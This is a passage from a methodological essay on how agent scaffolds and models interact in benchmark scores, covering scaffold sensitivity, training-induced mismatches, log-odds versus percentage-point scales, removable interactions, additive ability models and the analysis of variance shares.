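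The intervals are so wide because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web has 13 models, two scaffolds and 23 pairings, so ten models ran in both scaffolds. Its estimate of how models react to scaffolds in general comes mainly from how those ten reacted to one change. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 13 models and 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and the interaction estimate depends on the statistical model's assumptions. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, two models ran in both.

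Some models are unusually good at particular benchmarks, so using several benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a fixed number of tasks gives a reliability of about 0.44 if all of them come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they are spread over all nine. Around 14 tasks from each would give 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. But if a scaffold suits one model on every benchmark, only adding more scaffolds will remove that advantage.

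### Ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro

A more dramatic result circulated in September 2026, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It appeared in an AI-generated summary of Korolev (2026), *Fryday #8*, a Medium article, on the news site ClawBeat. According to the summary, GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% across ten coding scaffolds, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored between 15.2% and 36.0%. The rank correlation between the two models' scaffold leaderboards was −0.05. These numbers are second-hand, and the summary doesn't cite the study they came from, so readers can't check the settings or the number of runs.

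The leaderboards ranked the ten scaffolds, one by GLM-5.2's scores and the other by Gemma's. The correlation of −0.05 means that the two orders had almost nothing in common. It doesn't establish the summary's conclusion that the scaffold "can entirely reshuffle model rankings", because GLM-5.2 could have beaten Gemma in all ten scaffolds and still produced that correlation. The published ranges overlap, so Gemma may have led in some scaffolds, but GLM-5.2 must have led at least in the one where it scored 52.4%.

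Different variance components govern the two rankings. With many tasks, the expected correlation between two models' orderings of scaffolds is

σ²(scaffold) / [σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model×scaffold)]

The formula for the expected correlation between two scaffolds' orderings of models has σ²(model) in place of σ²(scaffold). If no scaffold is better than the others on average, the expected correlation between two models' orderings of scaffolds is zero, but two scaffolds' orderings of models can still have an expected correlation close to 1 if the models differ greatly in ability.

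Liu and Han's results are an example. The table shows the percentage of their 45 hard tasks that each model solved, averaged where runs were repeated.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 82 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 | 46 | 60 |
| HY4-Preview | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 42 | 40 |
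| Qwen3.8-27B | 44 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23 | 31 | 24 |

The best scaffold differs from model to model. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the scaffolds is −0.08, about the same as the SWE-bench Pro figure. But the models rank in nearly the same order under all three scaffolds, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. Only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moves much, from second in OpenCode to fourth in mini-SWE-agent. The −0.08 alone therefore doesn't show whether changing the scaffold reorders the models.

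Part of the disagreement in that table is noise, because most of the scaffolds' scores are close together. Noise is a less likely explanation on SWE-bench Pro, where each model's scores varied by more than 20 points. But a rank correlation from only ten scaffolds is imprecise. The 95% interval around −0.05 runs from roughly −0.65 to +0.6, so it doesn't rule out fairly strong agreement.

Some other models do score highest in the same scaffold. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in seven scaffolds each. A scaffold called Hermes Agent had the highest average score with each model. If the three orderings were unrelated, the chance of one scaffold coming first in all of them would be 1 in 49. The gaps between scaffolds still depended on the model. A scaffold called nanobot was 10.3 points behind Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.6-flash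 but 2.1 points behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Models trained inside a scaffold

Models react differently to a scaffold partly because some of them were trained in it. Developers often train a coding model on records of successful runs, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Both methods rely on runs in a particular scaffold, so the model learns that scaffold's tool names and message formats as well as how to code. If one model was trained in the old scaffold and another in the new one, each may outperform the other in the scaffold it was trained in.

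*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four of the best open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, along with the base models they were fine-tuned from, each in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that its training had not included. The base models' scores varied less between scaffolds, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the sensitivity to the scaffold, although a base model that solves few tasks also has less room to vary. The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite comes from this study.

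Some of the failures had little to do with coding. Two of the fine-tuned models had a context length that conflicted with a limit built into Claude Code, so their requests failed until the researchers found a workaround. The same models ran normally in OpenHands, the scaffold that supplied most of the public training records.

*Orchard* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The model Scale-SWE had no measurable score in any scaffold except its own because its output in the others was invalid. Orchard's own model, trained on 107,000 recorded runs from two scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands), scored between 45.0% and 64.3% across three scaffolds. Training on two scaffolds seems to have prevented complete failure, but the 19-point range is still large, and the model did substantially worse in Kimi-CLI, which was not part of its training.

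More varied training may reduce the problem further. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes testing the model in eight configurations from six scaffold families, with the same tasks and settings. DeepSeek found that the model's abilities carried over well between scaffolds, and attributes this to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. Liu and Han's results for the model largely support the finding that its abilities carry over. On their larger task set, its scores with the three scaffolds were within 2 points of each other, though on the hard tasks it scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent.

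### Tools that a model can't use well

A mismatch can arise even if nobody trained the model for a particular scaffold. In the newsletter AI Realist, msukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce a Qwen model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. In a scaffold where the model could only type shell commands, it scored about 28%. After the developer added a tool that replaces one piece of text in a file with another, the model scored 50.7%, close enough to the published figure that the difference could be due to chance. A rival model that edits files easily from the shell would have looked far better than Qwen in the first scaffold, and perhaps no better in the second.

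This is one developer's experiment, and a shell-only scaffold doesn't always hurt Qwen models. In Liu and Han's study, both Qwen models got their highest scores on the larger task set in mini-SWE-agent, which is also shell-only. Other features of the developer's scaffold may have contributed to the low score. Some models also adapt easily to different tools. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Removing the shell instead had just as little effect.

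Small models can be much less adaptable. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), all 1,000 of Seed-Coder-8B's attempts in OpenHands and all 1,000 in a scaffold called Qwen Code ended in a scaffold error without any code changes. Qwen3-8B had the same error in 61 of 1,000 attempts in OpenHands and 287 of 999 in Qwen Code.

The order of these two models also depends on the scaffold. In SWE-agent, the fuller scaffold from which mini-SWE-agent descends, Seed-Coder-8B solved 0.6% of tasks and Qwen3-8B solved 4.0%. In a simpler scaffold called weak-ReAct, the published differences imply scores of about 5% and 4%, which would put Seed-Coder-8B slightly ahead. That one-point lead may be noise, but the difference in the scaffold's effect on the two models is not. Moving from weak-ReAct to SWE-agent lowered Seed-Coder-8B's score by 4.4 points, with an interval from 3.1 to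 5.9, and barely changed Qwen3-8B's.

### Different routes to the same answer

A scaffold can also influence how a model approaches a task. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but Nadgir and colleagues found that the outcome differed on 12 tasks. Since the totals were equal, it solved six tasks only in CORE-Agent and six only in OpenCode.

Luck probably explains some of these differences. Liu and Han found that 13% of outcomes on SWE-bench Verified changed on a rerun. At that rate, running one scaffold twice would change about five of 39 outcomes. Nadgir and colleagues didn't rerun either of these two cells, so the rate on CORE-Bench could be higher. The analysis by Hardy and colleagues gives some independent support for a scaffold effect. It estimates an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they suit.

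A CORE-Bench question may ask about a figure in a paper. An agent can often answer it either by running the code and reading the text output, or by producing the figure and giving the image to a model that can interpret it. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to classify the methods agents used in 390 logs. The table shows how often each model got its answer from an image.

| Model | In its native scaffold | In CORE-Agent |
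| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 3% | 62% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 56% |

Agents that read an image after the paper's code had run properly passed 93% of the time. The pass rate was 47% for agents that fell back on an image after abandoning the original code, and 60% for those that had given up on running code altogether. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks, but their own classification of failures only partly supports this. It assigns 5 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures to a fallback on images or the web and 14 to a wrong metric or computation, although a bad fallback can also end in a wrong metric.

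When the paper's code didn't run, agents either found the cause and made a targeted fix or rewrote the code from scratch. Fixes succeeded 95.2% of the time and rewrites 67.8%. Agents in Codex CLI chose a direct fix 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. The gap in success rates was just as large, 96% against 68%, on the 26 tasks where agents tried both methods, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But a fix might not have worked in every case where an agent chose a rewrite, because some agents probably rewrote the code after failing to repair it.

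These habits explain why CORE-Agent might be a worse scaffold, but Opus 4.6 solved every task in it. The models differed in how they handled the problems it created. One task was to reproduce the accuracy of an image or data classifier built with the software library PyTorch. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the links and got the right answer.

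On the same task in the native scaffolds, GPT-5.4 finished and Opus 4.6 did not. Both models hit a crash caused by an overlong file path and fixed it in the same way, but Opus 4.6 reached the 45-minute limit after computing the correct value and before submitting it. Opus 4.6 had won the task in CORE-Agent because it repaired a fault in the scaffold, so neither result is much evidence of which model is better at reproducing papers.

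### Do models do best in their native scaffolds?

If training and tool formats matter this much, a model might do best in the scaffold its own developer built. Arjmandi tested this on 80 coding tasks the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Of these, 61 came from private company codebases and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. Each model attempted every task twice in its native scaffold and twice in the neutral one, deepagents.

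| Model | Native scaffold | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Both intervals leave room for an advantage of several points in either direction, and the average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. On tasks from company codebases, it scored 37.7% in the native scaffold and 46.7% in deepagents, a loss of 9.0 points. On contest problems it scored 84.2% and 60.5%, a gain of 23.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall difference:

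(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 = −1.25

The two effects would cancel exactly in a workload with 72% codebase tasks, and the test set had 76%. A team that works almost entirely on large codebases might do better with deepagents, while a team that solves short, self-contained problems might prefer the native scaffold. GPT-5.5 showed no such split. It solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, and its scores on codebase tasks differed by only 1.6 points.

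This split is a weak basis for choosing a scaffold because Arjmandi chose it after seeing the results, and it is no longer possible to tell how many other splits were considered. The adjusted p-value also depended on which tests the correction included. It was 0.10 with seven tests and 0.013 after a reviewer asked for one main test per hypothesis. The contest result is based on only 19 problems, and its interval runs from +2.6 to +44.7 points.

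Arjmandi chose the 80 tasks by first running both models in their native scaffolds on 256 tasks, then keeping all 24 on which they disagreed and adding 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Disagreements made up 9% of the original tasks but 30% of the final set, so the averages don't apply directly to the full collection. Opus 4.8 also ran into the 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 attempts in deepagents, but in only one in the native scaffold. The test graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished attempts passed. More time might have improved the deepagents score further.

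The ranking of the two models also changed between native and shared scaffolds. On codebase tasks, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 4 points when each ran in its native scaffold, but trailed it by 6.5 when both ran in deepagents. This shift of about 10.6 points is a little under two standard errors if the two models' estimates are independent, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Other comparisons also show little benefit from native scaffolds when the alternative works properly. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code three times on their 45 hard tasks, and it solved 36, 37 and 36 of them, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the other three.

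*TestEvo-Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents update a program's tests after its code changes, found a larger benefit. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.5% in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.5% in Gemini CLI, Google's own scaffold, and 68.6% in SWE-agent. But 14.1% of Opus 4.7's attempts in SWE-agent and 10.1% of Gemini's ended in a scaffold failure. Without those attempts, the success rates were about 77% and 76%, almost the same as in the native scaffolds.

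The native scaffolds' advantage on that benchmark therefore came almost entirely from their compatibility with the models. A developer who sees a similar gap should count the runs that ended in scaffold errors before switching scaffolds, because fixing those errors in the existing one might close most of the gap.

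## Choosing the scale and checking an additive fit

Most of the interactions described so far are measured in percentage points, and some may exist only because of that scale. A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a scaffold can't add 20 points to a model that already solves 90% of its tasks. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability of success, have no upper or lower limit. They are 0 when p is 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about +2.2 at 90%.

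### One effect that looks like three

Suppose a new scaffold adds exactly one unit of log-odds for every model, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Success in old scaffold | Log-odds, old → new | Success in new scaffold | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −2.2 → −1.2 | 23% | +13 |
| 50% | 0 → 1 | 73% | +23 |
| 90% | 2.2 → 3.2 | 96% | +6 |

In log-odds there is no interaction. In percentage points, the scaffold adds 23 to the 50% model and only 6 to the 90% model, an interaction of 6 − 23 = −17. A researcher might then try to explain why the strongest model makes poor use of the scaffold, when it gained less only because it was already close to 100%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* defines its variance components in log-odds because of this distortion near 0% and 100%.

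When scores are near 50%, equal gains in percentage points are also nearly equal in log-odds. In the first invented table, the scores rose from 40% to 50% and from 60% to 70%, which are gains of 0.41 and 0.44 in log-odds.

The conversion to log-odds works properly only when it is done task by task. A model with a 10% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 90% chance on the rest averages 50%. Adding one unit of log-odds on every task raises those chances to 23% and 96%, and the average to 60%. Converting the two averages instead would give a gain of 0.39 rather than 1.

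Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent, which gives infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every count. The log-odds are then 3.2 for 38 tasks out of 39 and 4.4 for all 39, so the last task adds more than 1, while going from 20 to 21 tasks adds only 0.1.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

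Loftus (1978) raised this problem for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. In a typical experiment, people in two conditions try to recall something after a short or long delay. If the share of correct answers falls further in one condition, the psychologist may conclude that people forget faster there. But this share only indicates how much information is left in memory, and the psychologist rarely knows the exact curve that connects the two. Loftus drew several curves that fit the same data; some preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

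No order-preserving change of scale, meaning one that gives higher numbers to higher scores, can remove a crossover. In the third invented table, the new scaffold took model A from 40% to 70% and model B from 60% to 50%. On any order-preserving scale, A's change is positive and B's is negative, so the two can't be equal, as an additive fit requires. Here the better scaffold depends on the model and the better model depends on the scaffold, but either reversal alone would rule out an additive fit on all such scales.

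In the second invented table, A rose from 40% to 50% and B from 60% to 90%. Log-odds don't remove this interaction, since the gains are 0.41 and 1.79. A scale that assigned 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four scores would remove it, because both gains would then be one unit. "Removable" means only that some scale would work, and there may be no good reason to use that scale. Loftus adds that knowing the curve is S-shaped doesn't make any more interactions interpretable, but knowing it has certain other shapes does. For example, if the curve is known to flatten as it rises, an interaction in which the gaps widen towards higher scores, as in this table, must also exist in the quantity behind the scores.

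*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline class, in which one factor has no effect at one level of the other. For example, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 18 points but made no difference on average to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's. If Qwen's true loss is exactly zero, no change of scale can remove the interaction, but if it is a fraction of a point, some change of scale can. Three repeats are too few to tell which is true. Clear crossovers may also be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal, and only four were nonremovable.

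According to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table (the two main effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. The interaction must be halved before comparing it with the main effects, because a main effect is an average of two differences. If half the interaction is smaller than both main effects, there is no crossover. If it is larger than the scaffold's main effect, the scaffolds change order, and if it is larger than the model's main effect, the models do. In the second invented table, half the interaction is 10 points and the main effects are 20 and 30, so the interaction is removable. In the third, half the interaction is 20 and the main effects are 10 and 0, so the scaffolds and the models both change order.

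With at least three models and three scaffolds, an interaction can be nonremovable even if nothing crosses over. These are hypothetical scores from Loftus, with models and scaffolds as the two factors:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Middle model | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Weak model | 10 | 35 | 55 |

The models have the same order in every column, and the scaffolds have the same order in every row. Suppose that some scale made the table additive. The strong model in scaffold 2 beats the middle model in scaffold 3 (70 against 65), so

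strong + scaffold 2 > middle + scaffold 3

The middle model in scaffold 1 beats the weak model in scaffold 2 (45 against 35), so

middle + scaffold 1 > weak + scaffold 2

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives strong + scaffold 1 > weak + scaffold 3. But the strong model scored 50 in scaffold 1 and the weak model scored 55 in scaffold 3, so no such scale exists. Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation. If the weak model had scored 40 in scaffold 3, the table would have passed the test.

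### When percentage points are the right scale

Loftus's argument concerns claims about what a score is meant to measure, such as a model's ability. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to treating interactions as facts about the scores themselves, and many practical decisions depend on those facts.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), which draws mainly on epidemiology, gives the example of a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But a doctor with only 100 doses should give them to the second group, where they would cure six more people, compared with three more in the first.

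The same reasoning applies when each solved task has a fixed value. On 1,000 tasks, the scaffold that adds one unit of log-odds would help the 50% model solve about 230 more and the 90% model about 60 more. It is worth nearly four times as much to the owner of the 50% model, although it adds the same log-odds to both.

Percentage points are less suitable when one failed step makes the whole job fail. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps. If a scaffold raises a stronger model's success rate per step from 90% to 96%, the chance of finishing the job rises from 12% to about 44%. If it raises a weaker model's rate from 50% to 73%, that chance stays below 1%. The scaffold therefore helps the stronger model far more, although it adds more percentage points per step to the weaker one.

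The choice of scale also affects claims that an interaction is negligible. Liu and Han's margin of 5 percentage points makes sense for someone who counts solved tasks. But going from 50% to 55% is a change of 0.2 in log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% is a change of 0.75.

### Adding abilities in log-odds

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied the additive model to log-odds. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, an agent's ability is the sum of two parts:

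success probability = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. (It is unrelated to the σ² of a variance component.)

For example, in their fit, the model MiniMax-M2.5 has an ability of 1.62, the scaffold Terminus 2 has an ability of −0.49, and the average SWE-bench Pro task has a difficulty of 0.41. Adding the two abilities and subtracting the difficulty gives 0.72, which corresponds to a 67% chance of success. Switching to the scaffold Terminus KIRA, which has an ability of 0.73, raises the chance to 88%. The same switch would take GPT-4o from 3% to 8% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 92% to 97%.

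If the formula were exactly right, only noise could produce a crossover. The scaffold with the higher ability would give every model a better chance of solving every task, and therefore a higher expected score.

Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to public results from four coding benchmarks. Only SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 can test whether the abilities add up, because the other two ran every model in the same scaffold. In the main test, they held out some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a successful run has a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

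| Prediction for an unseen pairing | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each task's average success rate, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A separate ability for each pairing, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive formula comes close to the best possible AUC, but AUC is not very sensitive to some prediction errors. Predictions based only on task difficulty reach about 0.85. If the formula overestimates an agent's ability, it still puts that agent's tasks in the right order, so the error affects AUC only through comparisons with other agents.

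In another of their experiments, which covered 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the sum of the two abilities differed from the pairing's actual ability by 0.79 on average. For a task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving, that error would give a prediction of 31% or 69%. Testing the new pairing on about ten random tasks would give an equally good estimate. The sum is therefore a useful first guess but a poor way to choose between scaffolds, because its average error is about two-thirds of the gap between Terminus 2 and Terminus KIRA.

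Ge and colleagues also compared the sum with other formulas, by hiding random individual results from SWE-bench Verified. These are the most informative of the eight:

| Formula for the agent's ability | AUC | What the formula implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model + scaffold | 0.939 | A scaffold adds the same log-odds for every model |
| Model + sensitivity × scaffold, with a separate sensitivity for each model | 0.939 | Some models depend more on the scaffold than others |
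| The larger of the two abilities | 0.937 | A better scaffold makes no difference until it overtakes the model |
| The smaller of the two abilities | 0.937 | The weaker part sets the limit |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.815 | The weaker part has more influence |

The sum and the formula with separate sensitivities tied for the highest score, and the latter contains an interaction. The formulas that use only the larger or only the smaller ability both scored within 0.002 of the sum, though they are nearly opposite accounts of how an agent works. The comparison can rule out a bad formula like the harmonic mean, but it can't show that interactions are absent. Even if the sum had clearly scored highest, that wouldn't make log-odds the one true scale, as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out about additive results in general.

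The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had run every model in Terminus 2, so as a further check, Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities from those runs alone. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the abilities estimated from the full data. They caution that the correlation may be so high because the full data contain only about three scaffolds per model (112 pairings for 38 models). The two sets of estimates also share data, since the Terminus 2 runs make up about a third of the pairings.

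Sparse data also make additivity look better. In the fit to all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once. Such a scaffold's ability can take whatever value makes its one pairing fit, so that pairing cannot count as evidence against the formula. Ge and colleagues also warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

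In a more direct, controlled test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before acting. Starace fitted the results in log-odds with and without interaction terms and found that the scaffold's effect varied significantly with the model, so changing from percentage points to log-odds didn't remove the interaction.

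But the simple loop used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, where a software fault interrupted many of the Claude models' runs. Leaving out the affected attempts doubled the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions, from 14 points to 28. The test also accounted for differences in question difficulty, but not for a model being unusually good or bad at a particular question. It therefore treated three attempts at one question as more independent than they were, which probably overstates the significance.

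### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Evidence against additivity also comes from SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Liu and Han's, audited 134 public submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard. Only 61 named a single usable model, and these covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models but filled only 55 of the 1,020 possible scaffold-model cells. A connected core of 20 cells, with ten scaffolds and seven models, was suitable for an additive fit. The fit accounted for 98.9% of the variance in the cells' scores (R² = 0.989).

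Liu and colleagues then tested nine two-by-two tables for interactions, measured in problems solved out of 500. Six interactions were significant after Holm's correction. The scaffold epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44. In two tables, the better scaffold depended on the model. Agentless beat epam-ai-run with GPT-4o but lost to it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interaction of 75.5 problems. The order of AutoCodeRover and epam-ai-run also reversed, with an interaction of 83.

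An additive model can fit almost perfectly even when interactions are large. The fit has 16 free parameters: the constant, nine for the ten scaffolds and six for the seven models. With 20 cells, that leaves only four degrees of freedom in which the data can depart from the additive model. Fitting the same model to 20 random numbers would give an average R² of 15/19, or 0.79. The usual adjustment for the number of parameters lowers the fit's R² from 0.989 to about 0.95.

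The remaining 1.1% of the variance can also include a large interaction. Suppose the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their total sum of squares is 19 × 20² = 7,600, and 1.1% of that is 84. An interaction of 83 problems, or 16.6 points, spread evenly over four cells leaves a residual of about 4 points in each. The sum of squares of these residuals is 69, which is within the 84. R² is high mainly because the scores vary so widely, but someone choosing between two good scaffolds cares about the residuals.

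The interaction tests have weaknesses too. All three interactions above involve epam-ai-run, whose three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. Had they used the lowest, 198, the lead over SWE-agent would have been 30 problems instead of 95, and the interaction would have been −21 instead of +44.

The p-values don't reflect this kind of variation, because Liu and colleagues resampled the problems but not the submissions. Five cells had repeat submissions, and the median range within a cell was 27 problems. If that is typical, the standard deviation is about 28 problems for one submission and about 57 for an interaction calculated from four single submissions. On this rough estimate, even the interaction of 83 is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The tests are good evidence that these particular submissions don't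 fit an additive model, but much weaker evidence that new versions of the same scaffolds would show the same interactions.

The p-values for the two reversals, both below 0.001, also apply to the interaction as a whole. A genuine reversal requires both leads to be real, and one of them could be small. The interaction between epam-ai-run and SWE-agent isn't a crossover, so some change of scale would remove it, but switching to log-odds only shrinks it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epam-ai-run's lead is 0.79 in log-odds. With Claude Sonnet 4, it is at most about 0.54, given that no submission solved more than 79.2% of the problems and assuming that both scaffolds solved at least a fifth.

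Confounding is a more basic problem. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together, tune them to each other, and differ in engineering effort and access to models, so a scaffold's apparent effect includes all of this. The submissions are also voluntary, and the usable cells favour models that several teams happened to build on. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. Ge and colleagues' estimates of scaffold ability have the same problem, since they also come from public leaderboards. Ge and colleagues note that a scaffold tends to get a high ability estimate if it appears only once, with a capable model.

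### How to check an additive fit

A reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the additive model in log-odds, using the result of every attempt at every task and not just the total scores. Count the degrees of freedom first, which are the number of cells minus (models + scaffolds − 1). For a complete grid of m models and s scaffolds, this is (m − 1)(s − 1). A scaffold that ran with only one model adds nothing to the test.
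2. Inspect the residuals. Add up the predicted probabilities in each cell to get the expected number of solved tasks, and subtract this from the actual number. Look for patterns, such as positive residuals for models in their native scaffolds, and compare the size of the residuals with the variation between reruns.
3. Predict held-out cells. Remove one cell, refit the model, predict the missing score and record the error in percentage points. The additive model should at least beat a prediction that uses the model's average and ignores the scaffold. Test any interaction terms in the same way, because they always improve the fit to the cells used for fitting but can make predictions worse, as *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found for the components of a scaffold.
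4. Look for crossovers. A convincing one needs two simple effects in opposite directions, each with an interval that excludes zero. If an interaction isn't a crossover, repeat the analysis on another plausible scale, as Wagenmakers and colleagues advise, and have more confidence in conclusions that hold on both.

An additive model fits the CORE-Bench results poorly in both percentage points and log-odds. Opus 4.6 solved 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 solved 20 in CORE-Agent and 33 in OpenCode. Predicting the last score from the other three gives 13 tasks if the effects add in percentage points, and 2 if they add in log-odds, with half a success and half a failure added to each count.

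Both models' results in this crossover are well supported. GPT-5.4's intervals for the two scaffolds don't overlap. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent and failed seven with the other scaffold, a difference with a p-value of 0.016. The cause of the reversal is less certain because the time limits and reasoning settings were unequal, but no change of scale could have made the prediction correct.

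## Asking whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in agents' success at scientific tasks to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) reports that scores on a coding benchmark varied almost eight times as much between scaffolds as between models. Both results can be correct, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks the researchers tested.

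### How analysis of variance produces a share

Analysis of variance squares the model term introduced earlier for every cell and adds up the squares, then does the same for the scaffold and interaction terms. In a complete grid, the three sums add up to the total of the scores' squared distances from their average. A factor's share is its sum divided by that total.

Suppose the average score is 50%, and the two scaffolds are 5 points below and above it. In the first row of this invented table, the two models are 20 points below and above average. In the second row, they are 3 points below and above.

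| Models | Scores in old scaffold | Scores in new scaffold | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±20 points | 25 and 65 | 35 and 75 | 94% | 6% |
| ±3 points | 42 and 48 | 52 and 58 | 26% | 74% |

The model's share is 20²/(20² + 5²) = 400/425 in the first row and 9/34 in the second. The new scaffold adds 10 points to every model in both rows, yet its share rises from 6% to 74%. Neither row contains an interaction, so shares depend on the sample even when the additive model is exactly right. Because the effects are squared, the models' share in the first row is sixteen times the scaffolds', although their effects are only four times as large.

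A small share doesn't mean a factor is unimportant either. In the earlier invented table with a crossover, the shares are 0% for the model, 20% for the scaffold and 80% for the interaction, although switching models changed the score by 20 points in each scaffold.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, to long-horizon tasks and frontier models of comparable capability. Long-horizon tasks need many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management.

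Zhang and colleagues define the scaffold variance as how much one model's scores vary across scaffolds, averaged over the models. The model variance is how much scores in one scaffold vary across models, averaged over the scaffolds. They argue that the scaffold variance is often comparable to or larger than the model variance. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the scaffold governs performance more than the model does. They would accept a crossed experiment within their regime as a refutation if the model variance was larger. That test suits the stronger claim, since a single experiment can hardly refute a claim about what is often true.

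Their theoretical argument treats the scaffold as the controller in a feedback loop. The scaffold determines what the model sees and remembers, so an agent's ability to recover from errors depends on it. This is a good reason to expect scaffolds to matter, but not to expect them to matter more than models. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a better model doesn't improve the response to an error, which seems too strong. In CORE-Agent, for example, Opus 4.6 repaired the broken data links that GPT-5.4 left alone.

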